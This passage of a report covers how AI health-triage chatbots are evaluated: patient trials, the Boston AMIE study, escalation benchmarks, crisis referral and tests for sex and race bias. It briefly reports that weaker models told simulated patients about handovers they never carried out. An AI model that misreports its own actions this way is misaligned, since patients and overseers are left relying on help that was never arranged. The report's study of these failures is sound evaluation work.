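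The gap is smaller for dispositions, which matter more for triage. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, so participants who copied their answers exactly would still have been wrong about 44% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the people using it could be due to chance. The comparison on conditions may also overstate the models' advantage, because an answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. A model that names several conditions has more chances to be right than a participant who names one.

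Many developers test chatbots on simulated patients, played by another language model, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also behaved too consistently, choosing the right disposition in either all ten runs or none in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. A scenario's scores with simulated patients only weakly predicted how often people would choose the right disposition, and did not predict how often they would name a relevant condition. Simulated patients can still help developers find faults cheaply, but a good score with them is not evidence that real people will make good decisions.

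The trial's main limitation is that its participants were acting as patients. They were given every symptom in plain language, which should have made the task easier, since a real patient has to notice that something is a symptom. But they also felt no pain or fear, were paid £2.25 each, and could not answer questions about details the scenario left out. Someone with a severe headache may read the reply more carefully, or may be too ill to read it at all. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants did.

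The models are also two years old. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but knowledge was not the main thing missing here. It matters more whether they have become better at asking for missing details and giving one clear instruction. In the CARE-Bench results described earlier, even newer models asked for more information in only about a third of the cases where they should have. Until someone repeats the trial with current models, an operator should not assume that a better benchmark score means patients will make better decisions.

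### The Boston clinic study

In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study that tested AMIE, a Google research system built on Gemini 2.5 models, with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An earlier version of the paper, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), gives the methods in detail. Adults with an urgent primary care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. Another doctor watched each chat by screen sharing and spoke to the patient afterwards.

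Of 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it and 98 went on to the appointment. In two of the unfinished chats, the patient's real reason for the visit differed from the one in their record. The real reason concerned pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other, both of which the study excluded.

The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat on safety grounds, though they could have if they saw a risk of harm, or if the patient became distressed by the AI or asked to stop. No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3.6%. More importantly, clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so AMIE had little opportunity to under-triage an emergency. The study also excluded people whose main language was not English and people who had only a phone to chat on.

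A supervisor is unlikely to stop a chat over a problem that a doctor can correct at the end. Brodeur and colleagues describe three times when a supervisor stepped in with a remark instead. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. Both are basic parts of triage, and the supervisors evidently thought that AMIE had not covered them well enough. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

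The *Lancet* version seems to count more of these. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one invented statement and five chats in which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to at most six chats. Unlike users of a public chatbot, those patients had a doctor on the line. A doctor also rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and made the patient anxious.

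AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and one of its first three did in 75%. These figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks later, without looking at AMIE's suggestions, but the doctor who had treated the patient may well have read them. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. If AMIE suggested a muscle strain and the doctor agreed after reading the transcript, the study would count this as a match even though the doctor's diagnosis was not independent of AMIE's.

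Doctors found the transcript helpful in preparing for 33 of the 44 visits where they had read it and returned a survey. For the other 54 of the 98 visits, they either returned no survey (38) or said they had not had a chance to read the transcript (16). They thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in more than half of the 44 visits. It is unknown whether those changes were for the better, because there was no comparison group of similar patients who did not use AMIE.

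Google, whose parent company paid for the study, announced it in a post titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Some patients and doctors said this in interviews, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI improves those relationships. The researchers are more careful in *The Lancet*, where, according to Hits Radio, they write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". The study therefore does not support an operator's case for an unsupervised front-door chatbot.

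### Whether people follow the advice

Asking people what they intend to do is the easiest way to study whether they follow advice. In the Dutch app study, 60% of users whom the app over-triaged said they would follow its advice. Alamoudi and colleagues infer that over-triage may lead to unnecessary visits. That is plausible, but the app over-triaged only ten people in the comparison with nurses, so the 60% is presumably six people.

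People often don't follow the advice they are given. As described earlier, between 42% and 69% of NHS 111 callers told to go to an emergency department went, depending on the study. Fewer than half of the patients whom the US COVID-19 tool classed as emergencies went within 48 hours. Some of the rest may have recovered, gone elsewhere or rightly judged that the advice was overcautious.

Cotte and colleagues studied both people's intentions and the care they went on to receive, which makes their study more informative than a survey of intentions. Xi (2026), in a summary for the website 2 Minute Medicine, reports that people became less uncertain after using an AI symptom assessment platform, and that it promoted more appropriate use of care.

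How strongly the result suggests that patients benefited depends on what "appropriate" means. If it means following the platform's advice, a platform with bad advice could score well. The finding is much stronger if a panel of doctors judged each decision separately. Less uncertainty is also not a benefit in itself, since a patient may become more confident in a wrong decision. Anyone using the study to assess a product needs to know how many people chose less care after using the platform and then turned out to be seriously ill.

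Longer studies can show how people use chatbots around their medical visits. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 people in China for four weeks. All of them had a current health problem, had used language models for health before and expected several medical visits that month. This group suits a study of how patients prepare for appointments, but the study cannot show whether chatbots keep people away from care, because all the participants were already planning to go.

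The earlier example of a chatbot with 90% sensitivity shows how much the patient's response matters. Of 200 people with an emergency, it told 180 to go to an emergency department. Suppose that people respond as NHS 111 callers did in the larger study, with 68.6% going when told to and 18.2% going when told to look after themselves. Then about 127 of the 200 reach the department. Raising the chatbot's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would bring in about five more. Raising the share who follow the advice to go from 68.6% to 78.6% would bring in 18 more. Very ill people are probably more likely to go than the average caller, so the real numbers would differ. But a developer who works only on accuracy may be neglecting the larger gain, because a blunt first sentence telling the patient to go now might save more lives than a better model.

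Many of the 127 people would have gone to hospital without the chatbot, so it helped fewer than 127. If 130 of the 200 would have gone anyway, the chatbot made things slightly worse, despite its 90% sensitivity. Measuring its effect requires a comparison with people who did not use it.

Evidence of this kind is scarce. The US COVID-19 study reported that its tool shortened the time to appropriate care, but it covered a single service during a surge in demand and had no randomised comparison. None of the studies in this section randomly assigned people with their own symptoms to a triage tool or usual care and then followed their health.

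### What each design can establish

The designs below run from the most to the least informative about patient welfare.

| Design | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with real patients, followed through health records | Whether the system leaves patients better or worse off than usual care | None above |
| Real users followed to the care they received | What people do after getting advice, and, with health records, who came to harm | Cotte and colleagues; the US COVID-19 tool |
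| Randomised trial with acted scenarios | Whether the system changes people's decisions | Bean and colleagues |
| Real patients triaged by both the system and a clinician | How often the two disagree | Finland, Canada and the Netherlands |
| Supervised trial without a comparison group | Whether patients can use the system, and whether obvious problems appear | Boston |
| Written cases | Whether the system gives the right answer when it has the facts | The vignette tests |

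The middle of this ranking is debatable. The trial by Bean and colleagues shows cause better than any follow-up study because participants were assigned a chatbot at random. It ranks below those studies here because none of its participants were ill, so it could not record delayed treatment for a heart attack or an unnecessary night in hospital. It would rank first for someone deciding whether a chatbot adds anything to a search engine. A follow-up study deserves its place only if it traces nearly all its patients. If those who died or gave up are missing, it may be more misleading than a good set of vignettes.

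The cheaper studies are still worth doing first. A system that sends patients with heart attacks home in written test cases should not be tested on real patients, and supervised use can reveal faults before anyone has to rely on the advice. But a system that passes one stage still needs to be tested at the next, as the Bean trial showed.

A randomised trial with real patients would have to be large, because emergencies are rare. Suppose 20% of people with an emergency currently reach care too late and a triage system could cut this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 1,800 people with emergencies. If 2% of users have one, the trial would need about 90,000 users, and more if it randomised whole practices instead of individuals. Few research teams could recruit that many on their own, but the number is modest for a national operator, since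 it is less than 2% of the clinical requests that practices in England received online in June 2026.

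## Testing whether the system escalates when it should

Emergencies are rare among users of a front-door system, so an operator that waits for real ones will learn slowly, and patients will be harmed by the failures it learns from. It can instead test the system with scripted emergencies for which clinicians have already agreed on the right disposition. A single pass or fail would show little about what went wrong, because escalation has six steps and can fail at any of them.

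| Step | Test | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the red flag | Mention it in passing, in a message about something else | The reply deals with the request and leaves out the danger |
| Ask for what is missing | Hold back one decisive fact and give it only on request | The disposition rests on a guess |
| Raise the urgency | Add the decisive fact in a later message | The first disposition stands |
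| Say so plainly | Show the reply to lay readers and ask what they would do next | The right advice is there, but readers miss it |
| Hand over to a human who is available | Stage the emergency at night, or when the queue is full | The alert goes to an inbox that nobody is reading |
| Check that the patient arrived | Have the patient agree to go and then not turn up | Nobody finds out |

### Noticing and asking

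*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the tools of an online clinic, such as booking appointments and requesting repeat prescriptions. Each model dealt with 1,200 simulated patients, played by another language model. The model being tested could read the patient's record but had to find out why the patient had come. Pass rates for triage ran from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. The models often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. If the woman with the tight chest began by asking for an appointment next week, a model that did this would book it and miss a possible heart attack.

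Models are especially poor at asking for missing facts. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the staged cases of CARE-Bench, where asking for more information was one of four possible actions. Asking was the right action at 37 points. The best model, GPT Sol, asked at ten of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked at none.

The researchers then separately asked one of the five, a decision model called Jev, whether there was enough information to recommend care. Jev flagged 36 of the 37 points, but also 54 of the 98 where no question was needed. A stricter cut-off caught 26 of the 37 with 15 false alarms. An operator could add such a yes-or-no check before every disposition and adjust the cut-off, although only one model has shown this gain. All five models ran with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so they might do better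 with more reasoning.

### Raising the urgency as facts arrive

Srirag and colleagues tested whether facts that emerge later in a conversation improve a model's triage. Six models assigned an urgency level at five points in each nurse-patient conversation: after the first four turns, which cover the main complaint, and after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining turns. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

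The extra conversation did not significantly improve any of the six models, and two got significantly worse. On the larger set, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.39 after four turns and 0.35 at the end, while GPT-5.5 went from 0.32 to 0.33. The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they received the complete hospital record at once. Scores were higher on the clinicians' conversations than on the simulated ones, but later turns again brought no clear gain.

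Deleting the opening complaint lowered the scores, but deleting stretches of the later conversation barely changed them. The researchers conclude that models anchor on the complaint. Moving the complaint to the end of the conversation returned the final scores to normal, so the models seem to depend on the complaint itself rather than on whatever comes first.

As in the earlier tests, the models could notice red flags without acting on them. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list red flags in the later turns, the two agreed on an average of 3.8 per simulated conversation for the most urgent patients. But the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read gave the right urgency level a lower probability as the conversation went on.

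In another test, the models could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level. Most chose by the halfway point, while the same three expert clinicians tended to wait longer. The best model's kappa was 0.30, against 0.89 or more for the clinicians. Every model also under-triaged the most urgent patients at every point. A vote among several models would not solve this, because they agreed with each other more than with the right answer.

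These models read conversations led by a nurse, so the study does not show how well they would triage if they asked the questions themselves. Most of the conversations were also artificial. Still, the clinicians read the same kind of text and triaged far better, so missing information cannot explain the gap.

### Sent today or sent now

A system can raise a patient's urgency rating but still set it too low. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on patterns in 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centres. The right answer was immediate referral for 100 patients, same-day referral for 60 and treatment at the health centre for 40. The emergencies included meningitis and sepsis, which can kill within hours.

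The benchmark's lenient safety measure counts an emergency as safe unless the model keeps the patient at the health centre. All three models scored 100% on it. The strict measure requires immediate referral, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 23% on it. It referred the other 77 emergencies for same-day rather than immediate care.

Gabriel and Olawuyi also try to detect the opposite fault, escalating everyone. Their Escalation Bias Index is the lenient sensitivity minus the specificity, which is the share of treatable patients whom the model rightly kept at the health centre. A system that refers everyone immediately has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 1, the maximum.

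| System | Strict sensitivity | Lenient sensitivity | Specificity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone immediately | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 100% | 95.0% | 0.05 |

An index of 0 is supposed to mean balance, but Llama 3.1 8B scores closest to 0 despite delaying 77 emergencies. The index uses the lenient measure of sensitivity, so it also misses these delays. With the strict measure, the model would score −0.72, which would make the problem obvious. Even then, a system that tossed a coin between immediate referral and local treatment would score about 0, because the index measures which of the two a system leans towards, not how accurate it is.

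A system that sends everyone to hospital fails at triage because it doesn't separate urgent cases from the rest. In the earlier example, where 2% of users have an emergency, 9,800 of every 10,000 users would make an unnecessary trip, and the 200 with emergencies would wait in the same queue. Patients who learn that the system always recommends hospital also have good reason to ignore it.

Gabriel and Olawuyi weigh under-escalation against over-escalation by assigning a penalty to each error. In their balanced setting, the penalty is 20 for treating an emergency locally, 8 for delaying it until later that day, and 3 for sending a treatable patient to hospital immediately. The method is sensible, but the published totals don't follow from the published penalties. They report that Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest average penalty, at 1.86 per patient, but referring everyone immediately would average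 only 1.20 under the same penalties. Recalculating from the published errors gives roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The totals also depend on the mix of patients, and half of these patients were emergencies. If only 2% were emergencies and everyone else could be treated locally, the same costs would give totals of about 2.9 for referring everyone and about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The model would have a much lower total even though it delays three-quarters of emergencies. An operator that compares systems by cost should first set a minimum strict sensitivity and discard any system below it.

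The paper's claim that all three models have a formal failure mode is wrong too, since by its own definitions Claude Sonnet 4.6 has none. Both researchers work for Iyawo Health, whose clinical AI serves 50 Nigerian health centres. The finding of 77 delayed emergencies doesn't depend on any of this.

### Plain instructions and "if it gets worse"

Most triage advice covers what to do now and what to do if symptoms get worse. Harada checked that the second part was at least as urgent as the first, a rule he calls escalation monotonicity. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to see a doctor today, but to phone an advice line if her symptoms get worse. She would get less help as her condition deteriorated. Testers can check this by rating both pieces of advice on the same urgency scale.

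Following the rule is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee safe advice. "Rest at home, and see a pharmacist if it gets worse" follows the rule but is dangerous advice for someone having a heart attack. In Harada's audit, the model mostly followed the rule, but both pieces of advice often fell short of the safe minimum. Evaluators therefore also need to check the advice about what to do now against the reference standard.

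Testers should also check whether the chatbot tells patients to seek urgent care only if something happens that has already happened. Many free-text answers in the ChatGPT Health replication made escalation conditional. Advice to call an ambulance if chest tightness spreads is little use to a woman whose jaw has been aching for an hour, unless she recognizes the ache as a sign of it spreading.

Fluent replies can make omissions hard to notice. In *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark of heart care, answers on managing emergencies averaged 86.8 out of 100 for overall quality but covered only about 35% of the key points. The missing points included details such as when to escalate. Scorers should therefore check answers against a list of required points rather than rely on a general impression.

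### Benchmarks that score emergency referral

OpenAI's HealthBench, the best-known health chatbot benchmark, has 5,000 conversations, each with a marking scheme written by doctors. Each criterion adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

A study by You and colleagues used 453 conversations from HealthBench's emergency-referral theme. Doctors had classed 139 as emergencies, 134 as non-emergencies and 180 as conditional, meaning that the need for emergency care depended on something the patient had not said. Each of the five models sent at most 6 of the 134 non-emergencies for immediate care, and they recognised between 62% and 86% of the conditional cases. But the models only had to name the category, and HealthBench accepts a reply that lists the possible conditions without asking about any of them.

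Because HealthBench adds up points, a response that fails to tell the user to call an ambulance can partly make up for it with good marks for accuracy and completeness. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) handles this better by flagging safety-critical errors separately, and no other mark can cancel the flag.

Two benchmarks with the HealthBench name are less relevant to front-door triage. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), so a high score is little evidence of good advice to patients. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) selects 610 mental health conversations. Its five leading models score between 0.61 and 0.63 out of 1, which is too close to rank them. The score also covers much more than referral.

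### Handing over, and checking that the patient arrived

If a system can message a clinician or put a patient in a queue, testers should read its log as well as its reply. Vatanparvar and colleagues did this and found that the weakest models' replies often described actions the models had never carried out. A patient waiting for a call from a nurse nobody has contacted is worse off than one who was told to ring. The strongest models failed on safety or carrying out tasks in only 1% to 3% of cases, but these failures included leaving out crisis services in an emergency.

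A message that is sent can still reach the wrong person. In Mark Simpson's case, his GP practice received a detailed summary that no GP saw. Testers should therefore continue the test until a qualified person has answered, and record how long that took.

Some handovers work only if the patient has set them up beforehand. In 2026, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT feature that can contact someone the user trusts, but setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). Tests should include a user who has never opened the settings.

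The benchmarks above stop at the last message, but many NHS 111 callers who were told to go to the emergency department did not go. An operator connected to a hospital can run a drill in which a dummy patient accepts the referral but never arrives, and time how long it takes for someone to call. A public chatbot has no access to hospital records, but it can at least ask whether the patient is on the way and who is with them.

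### Crisis referral for suicidal users

California and New York both require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Current models do this reliably when the user is explicit. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026, in which 99.7% of first replies recommended outside help. That is much better than the erratic crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, though the researchers tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their apps.

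In the script, the user then refused the help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through nearly all ten. In all five cases where the researchers compared two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

It is unclear whether more persistence is better. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during the refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about it once the user had changed the subject. Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it. Someone may refuse to phone a crisis line because a parent is in the next room, and a chatbot that asked why could suggest texting instead.

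First replies also leave out steps towards help. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) scored 25 models on 718 crisis conversations in which clinicians wrote the user messages. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps towards help that clinicians had specified. The researchers read 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5%. This implies that models offered no such route in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis.

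Rein and colleagues also found that one model, as its provider served it, returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, including 34% of those with an escalating pattern of distress. A test for harmful replies would miss this failure, so scorers should count an empty reply as a failed escalation.

Emergencies without stated suicidal intent are harder for chatbots to triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) presented each case in one long message containing every relevant fact. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always placing them in the "within 24 to 48 hours" category. In these cases, their responses often identified severe deterioration but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as reassuring.

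Real users may never put all the facts into one message. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each scenario had five warning signs, none of which was a crisis on its own. They gave six models the signs either in one message or spread across 21 turns about everyday tasks, such as cooking with whatever was in the cupboard.

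| Models | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

Three support workers set that standard, and others might set a different one. But both versions contained the same signs and were judged by the same standard, so the drop comes from how the user disclosed those signs. An operator that tests only explicit messages will overestimate how many people in distress its system would help.

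### A scripted conversation and how to score it

The same method works for physical symptoms. In this hypothetical script, the 58-year-old woman's first message says that she used a rowing machine two days ago and that her chest has been sore since then when she lifts her arms. In her second message, she adds that a tightness came on this morning while she was sitting, that it spreads to her jaw, and that she is short of breath. In her third, she says it is probably the rowing machine and she would rather wait until tomorrow.

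A reasonable answer key would require the system to respond to the first message by asking whether the pain spreads and whether she is short of breath. Advising her to see a doctor in the next day or two would be acceptable at that stage. After the second message, the only acceptable answer would be to tell her to call an ambulance now. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) supports this, since its criteria class both radiating chest pain and acute shortness of breath as emergencies. After the third message, the system should still tell her to call an ambulance and ask what is holding her back.

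Suppose the chatbot first suggests stretching, and seeing a doctor this week if the soreness persists. After the second message, it replies that pain spreading to the jaw can come from the heart, and that she should see a doctor today and call an ambulance if the pain gets worse.

| Check | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for missing facts | Fail | The first reply contained no questions |
| Noticed the red flag | Pass | It connected the jaw pain with the heart |
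| Raised the urgency, lenient | Pass | The advice moved from "this week" to "today" |
| Raised the urgency, strict | Fail | The right answer was an ambulance now |
| "If worse" at least as urgent as "now" | Pass | An ambulance is more urgent than a doctor today |
| Clear escalation, from 1 to 5 | 2 | It recognised something serious but recommended the wrong pathway |
| Safety-critical error | Yes | A possible heart attack would go untreated for hours |

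The last two rows use the scale and the flag from *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. The reply passes three of the checks, so a scorer who averaged them might call it mediocre, but the flag means the whole conversation fails.

Three variants of the script help to locate the fault. The first puts all the facts into the opening message. If the chatbot calls for an ambulance here but did not in the original script, it can recognise the emergency but fails to combine facts that arrive separately. In the second, the woman mentions the jaw pain and breathlessness only if asked, which shows what happens when the chatbot doesn't ask. In the third, she instead reports in her second message that the soreness has eased and that she feels it only when she presses on the muscle. This should not raise the urgency, so a chatbot that calls for an ambulance anyway has failed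 to distinguish reassuring symptoms from worrying ones.

Each variant needs many runs, because 20 passes out of 20 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. But after the first few dozen runs, an operator will probably learn more from writing a new script than from rerunning the old one.

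## Testing for unequal treatment

Another variant of the rowing-machine script changes the 58-year-old woman to a man of the same age and keeps every symptom the same. If the chatbot calls an ambulance for him but offers her an appointment, the symptoms cannot explain the difference. Evaluators use paired cases like these, as in the ChatGPT Health study, to count how often and in which direction the disposition changes when one attribute is changed. Comparisons between real women and real men are harder to interpret because the two groups come in with different complaints at different ages.

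Two measures summarise the result:

- Flip rate = the share of pairs in which the two versions get different dispositions.
- Directional ratio = the number of pairs in which the woman's version gets the less urgent disposition, divided by the number in which the man's does. A ratio of 1 means no lean either way.

Neither is enough alone, as two hypothetical systems tested on 1,000 pairs show.

| | System A | System B |
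|---|---|---|
| Woman's version less urgent | 36 | 150 |
| Man's version less urgent | 4 | 150 |
| Flip rate | 4% | 30% |
| Directional ratio | 9 | 1 |
| Answers that change when the same text is run twice | 1% | 30% |

A is biased, but an operator that rejected any system with a flip rate above 5% would accept A and reject B. A fair system would produce a split as uneven as A's 36 to 4 less than once in a million tests. B changes its answer just as often when nothing about the patient changes, so its flips are not evidence that the patient's sex affects its answers. B is still a poor triage system, because its recommendation for a patient depends partly on chance.

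The counts should also be reported with the ratio. Nine pairs against one in a set of 10,000 gives the same ratio as System A, but hardly any women would be affected.

### Measuring the noise first

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a clinical model gives different decisions on identical input. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared the runs in pairs. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, where the model had no criteria to follow. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a single noise limit for all models makes little sense.

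It is tempting to subtract the noise from the flip rate and call the rest bias. For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to escalate, the researchers show why this fails:

Expected flip rate = average noise of the two versions + (difference in escalation probability)²

Suppose a chatbot escalates the man in 50% of runs and the woman in 40%. Two runs of his text disagree 50% of the time, and two runs of hers disagree 48% of the time. The expected flip rate between his runs and hers is the average of those two figures, 49%, plus the square of the gap in escalation rates, 0.1² or 1%, which gives 50%. A tester who measured the noise only on the man's version would find 50% both times and conclude that sex made no difference, even though the chatbot escalates the woman 10 percentage points less often.

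The direction of the differences shows unequal treatment, since the chatbot escalates only the man in 30% of pairs and only the woman in 20%. If sex made no difference, each pair in which the chatbot escalates only one patient would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven under that assumption. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-to-1 ratio between the two directions, evaluators need about 70 such pairs. If 10% of pairs differ, that means about 700 different cases. Evaluators should also break the results down by complaint, since a bias against women with chest pain and one against men with headaches could cancel out in the overall results.

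### Women and men in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department. The records contained no names, so they added first names that fitted each patient's sex and race, then swapped the sex and name to make the second version. They asked five models to give each version an urgency level on the Emergency Severity Index. They decided before the test to treat a flip rate (the share of pairs in which the level changed) of up to 5% as noise. The last two columns below are calculated from their flip rates and ratios.

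| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio (95% confidence interval) | Woman less urgent, per 1,000 pairs | Man less urgent, per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 82 | 38 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 67 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 52 | 47 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 61 | 66 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 210 | 228 |

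All five models exceeded the 5% limit, and DeepSeek under-triaged the woman about twice as often as the man. Under-triage here means only that one version got a less urgent level than its twin. Nemotron's net disadvantage to men, 18 per 1,000 pairs, is about the same size as Gemini's to women, 17 per 1,000. Young and Matthews call Nemotron's lean against men small, and its ratio is much smaller than Gemini's, but Nemotron changes its answer more often.

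The claim that all five flip rates exceed noise is weaker than it looks. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 answers changed on a second run, and they used a different hosting service for that test. Another of their experiments suggests that other models are far noisier. They removed the name, age and sex from every case, which should have made the two texts in each pair identical. Gemini's flip rate fell to 0.5%, but DeepSeek's was 11.9%, Mistral's 13.5% and Nemotron's 63.5%. Unless some of those details remained, these flips are noise, and so are most of the flips in the table for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron.

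DeepSeek's lean against women stands despite this objection because, although its flips were mostly noise, their direction was not. When the patient's details were removed, its flip rate hardly changed, but its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00.

The tendency to rate women as less urgent than men was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83. For the woman with the tight chest, these figures matter far more than either model's average. Gemini's ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those 65 and over. In human care for heart attacks, the gap in deaths between women and men is widest among young patients, so a tester who looked only for known human patterns would have focused on the wrong age group.

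A comparison of group averages would not have revealed the problem. Among patients whom DeepSeek placed at the same urgency level, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. On that measure, DeepSeek tied for the fairest of the five.

Telling the models to ignore demographics barely helped DeepSeek, whose ratio was still 2.12. It reduced Gemini's ratio to 1.10, but the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano rose roughly threefold or more. As in the ChatGPT Health replication, a fix that helps one model can harm another. Removing the name and sex while keeping the age lowered DeepSeek's ratio to 1.25. Removing the age as well eliminated the lean, but triage requires the patient's age.

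None of these models is current. The study also doesn't show that any patient would have been harmed, because nobody established which version in each pair had the right urgency.

### Race, income and other labels

Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social labels but the same clinical details. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often as clinically indicated, according to the study's abstract. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as high-income.

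The study compared overall rates for each label, which are less affected by noise than individual flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that Omar and colleagues also ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repeats. So the labels probably caused the differences, at least in the models tested, which are now more than a year and a half old.

Some newer results are more reassuring about race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stating the patient's race and sex outright or implying them through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The few differences that survived correction within single models favoured Black patients. But the models only had to rate pain and choose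 a painkiller in a short fixed format, a much narrower task than triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also found no significant effect of race or sex, but it had too few cases to rule one out.

The pain study also shows how the choice of names can produce a false finding. One model seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but the gap came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other name were similar to those for the other groups. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the researchers might have reported a bias against white men. Testers should therefore use several names per group. They should also test combinations of attributes, since *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found biases tied to particular combinations of sex and race.

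Details of a patient's life may affect triage more than an explicit racial label does. Young and Matthews cite a triage study by Jarrett and colleagues in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one such detail at a time to 352 records of children's emergency visits. They instructed the models to ignore such details, but the models often changed their answers anyway. Across all the details, one small model the researchers had trained on triage cases changed 5% of its answers, while MedGemma-27B-IT, a much larger medical model, changed 41%.

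The results for housing show that counting changes without noting their direction can miss unequal treatment. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about as often when the text mentioned stable housing (18.8% of cases) as when it mentioned homelessness (18.2%), but mostly in opposite directions. Nearly all the changes for stable housing were towards less urgent care (18.2% of cases, against 0.6% towards more urgent care), while most of those for homelessness were towards more urgent care (15.6%, against 2.6% towards less urgent care).

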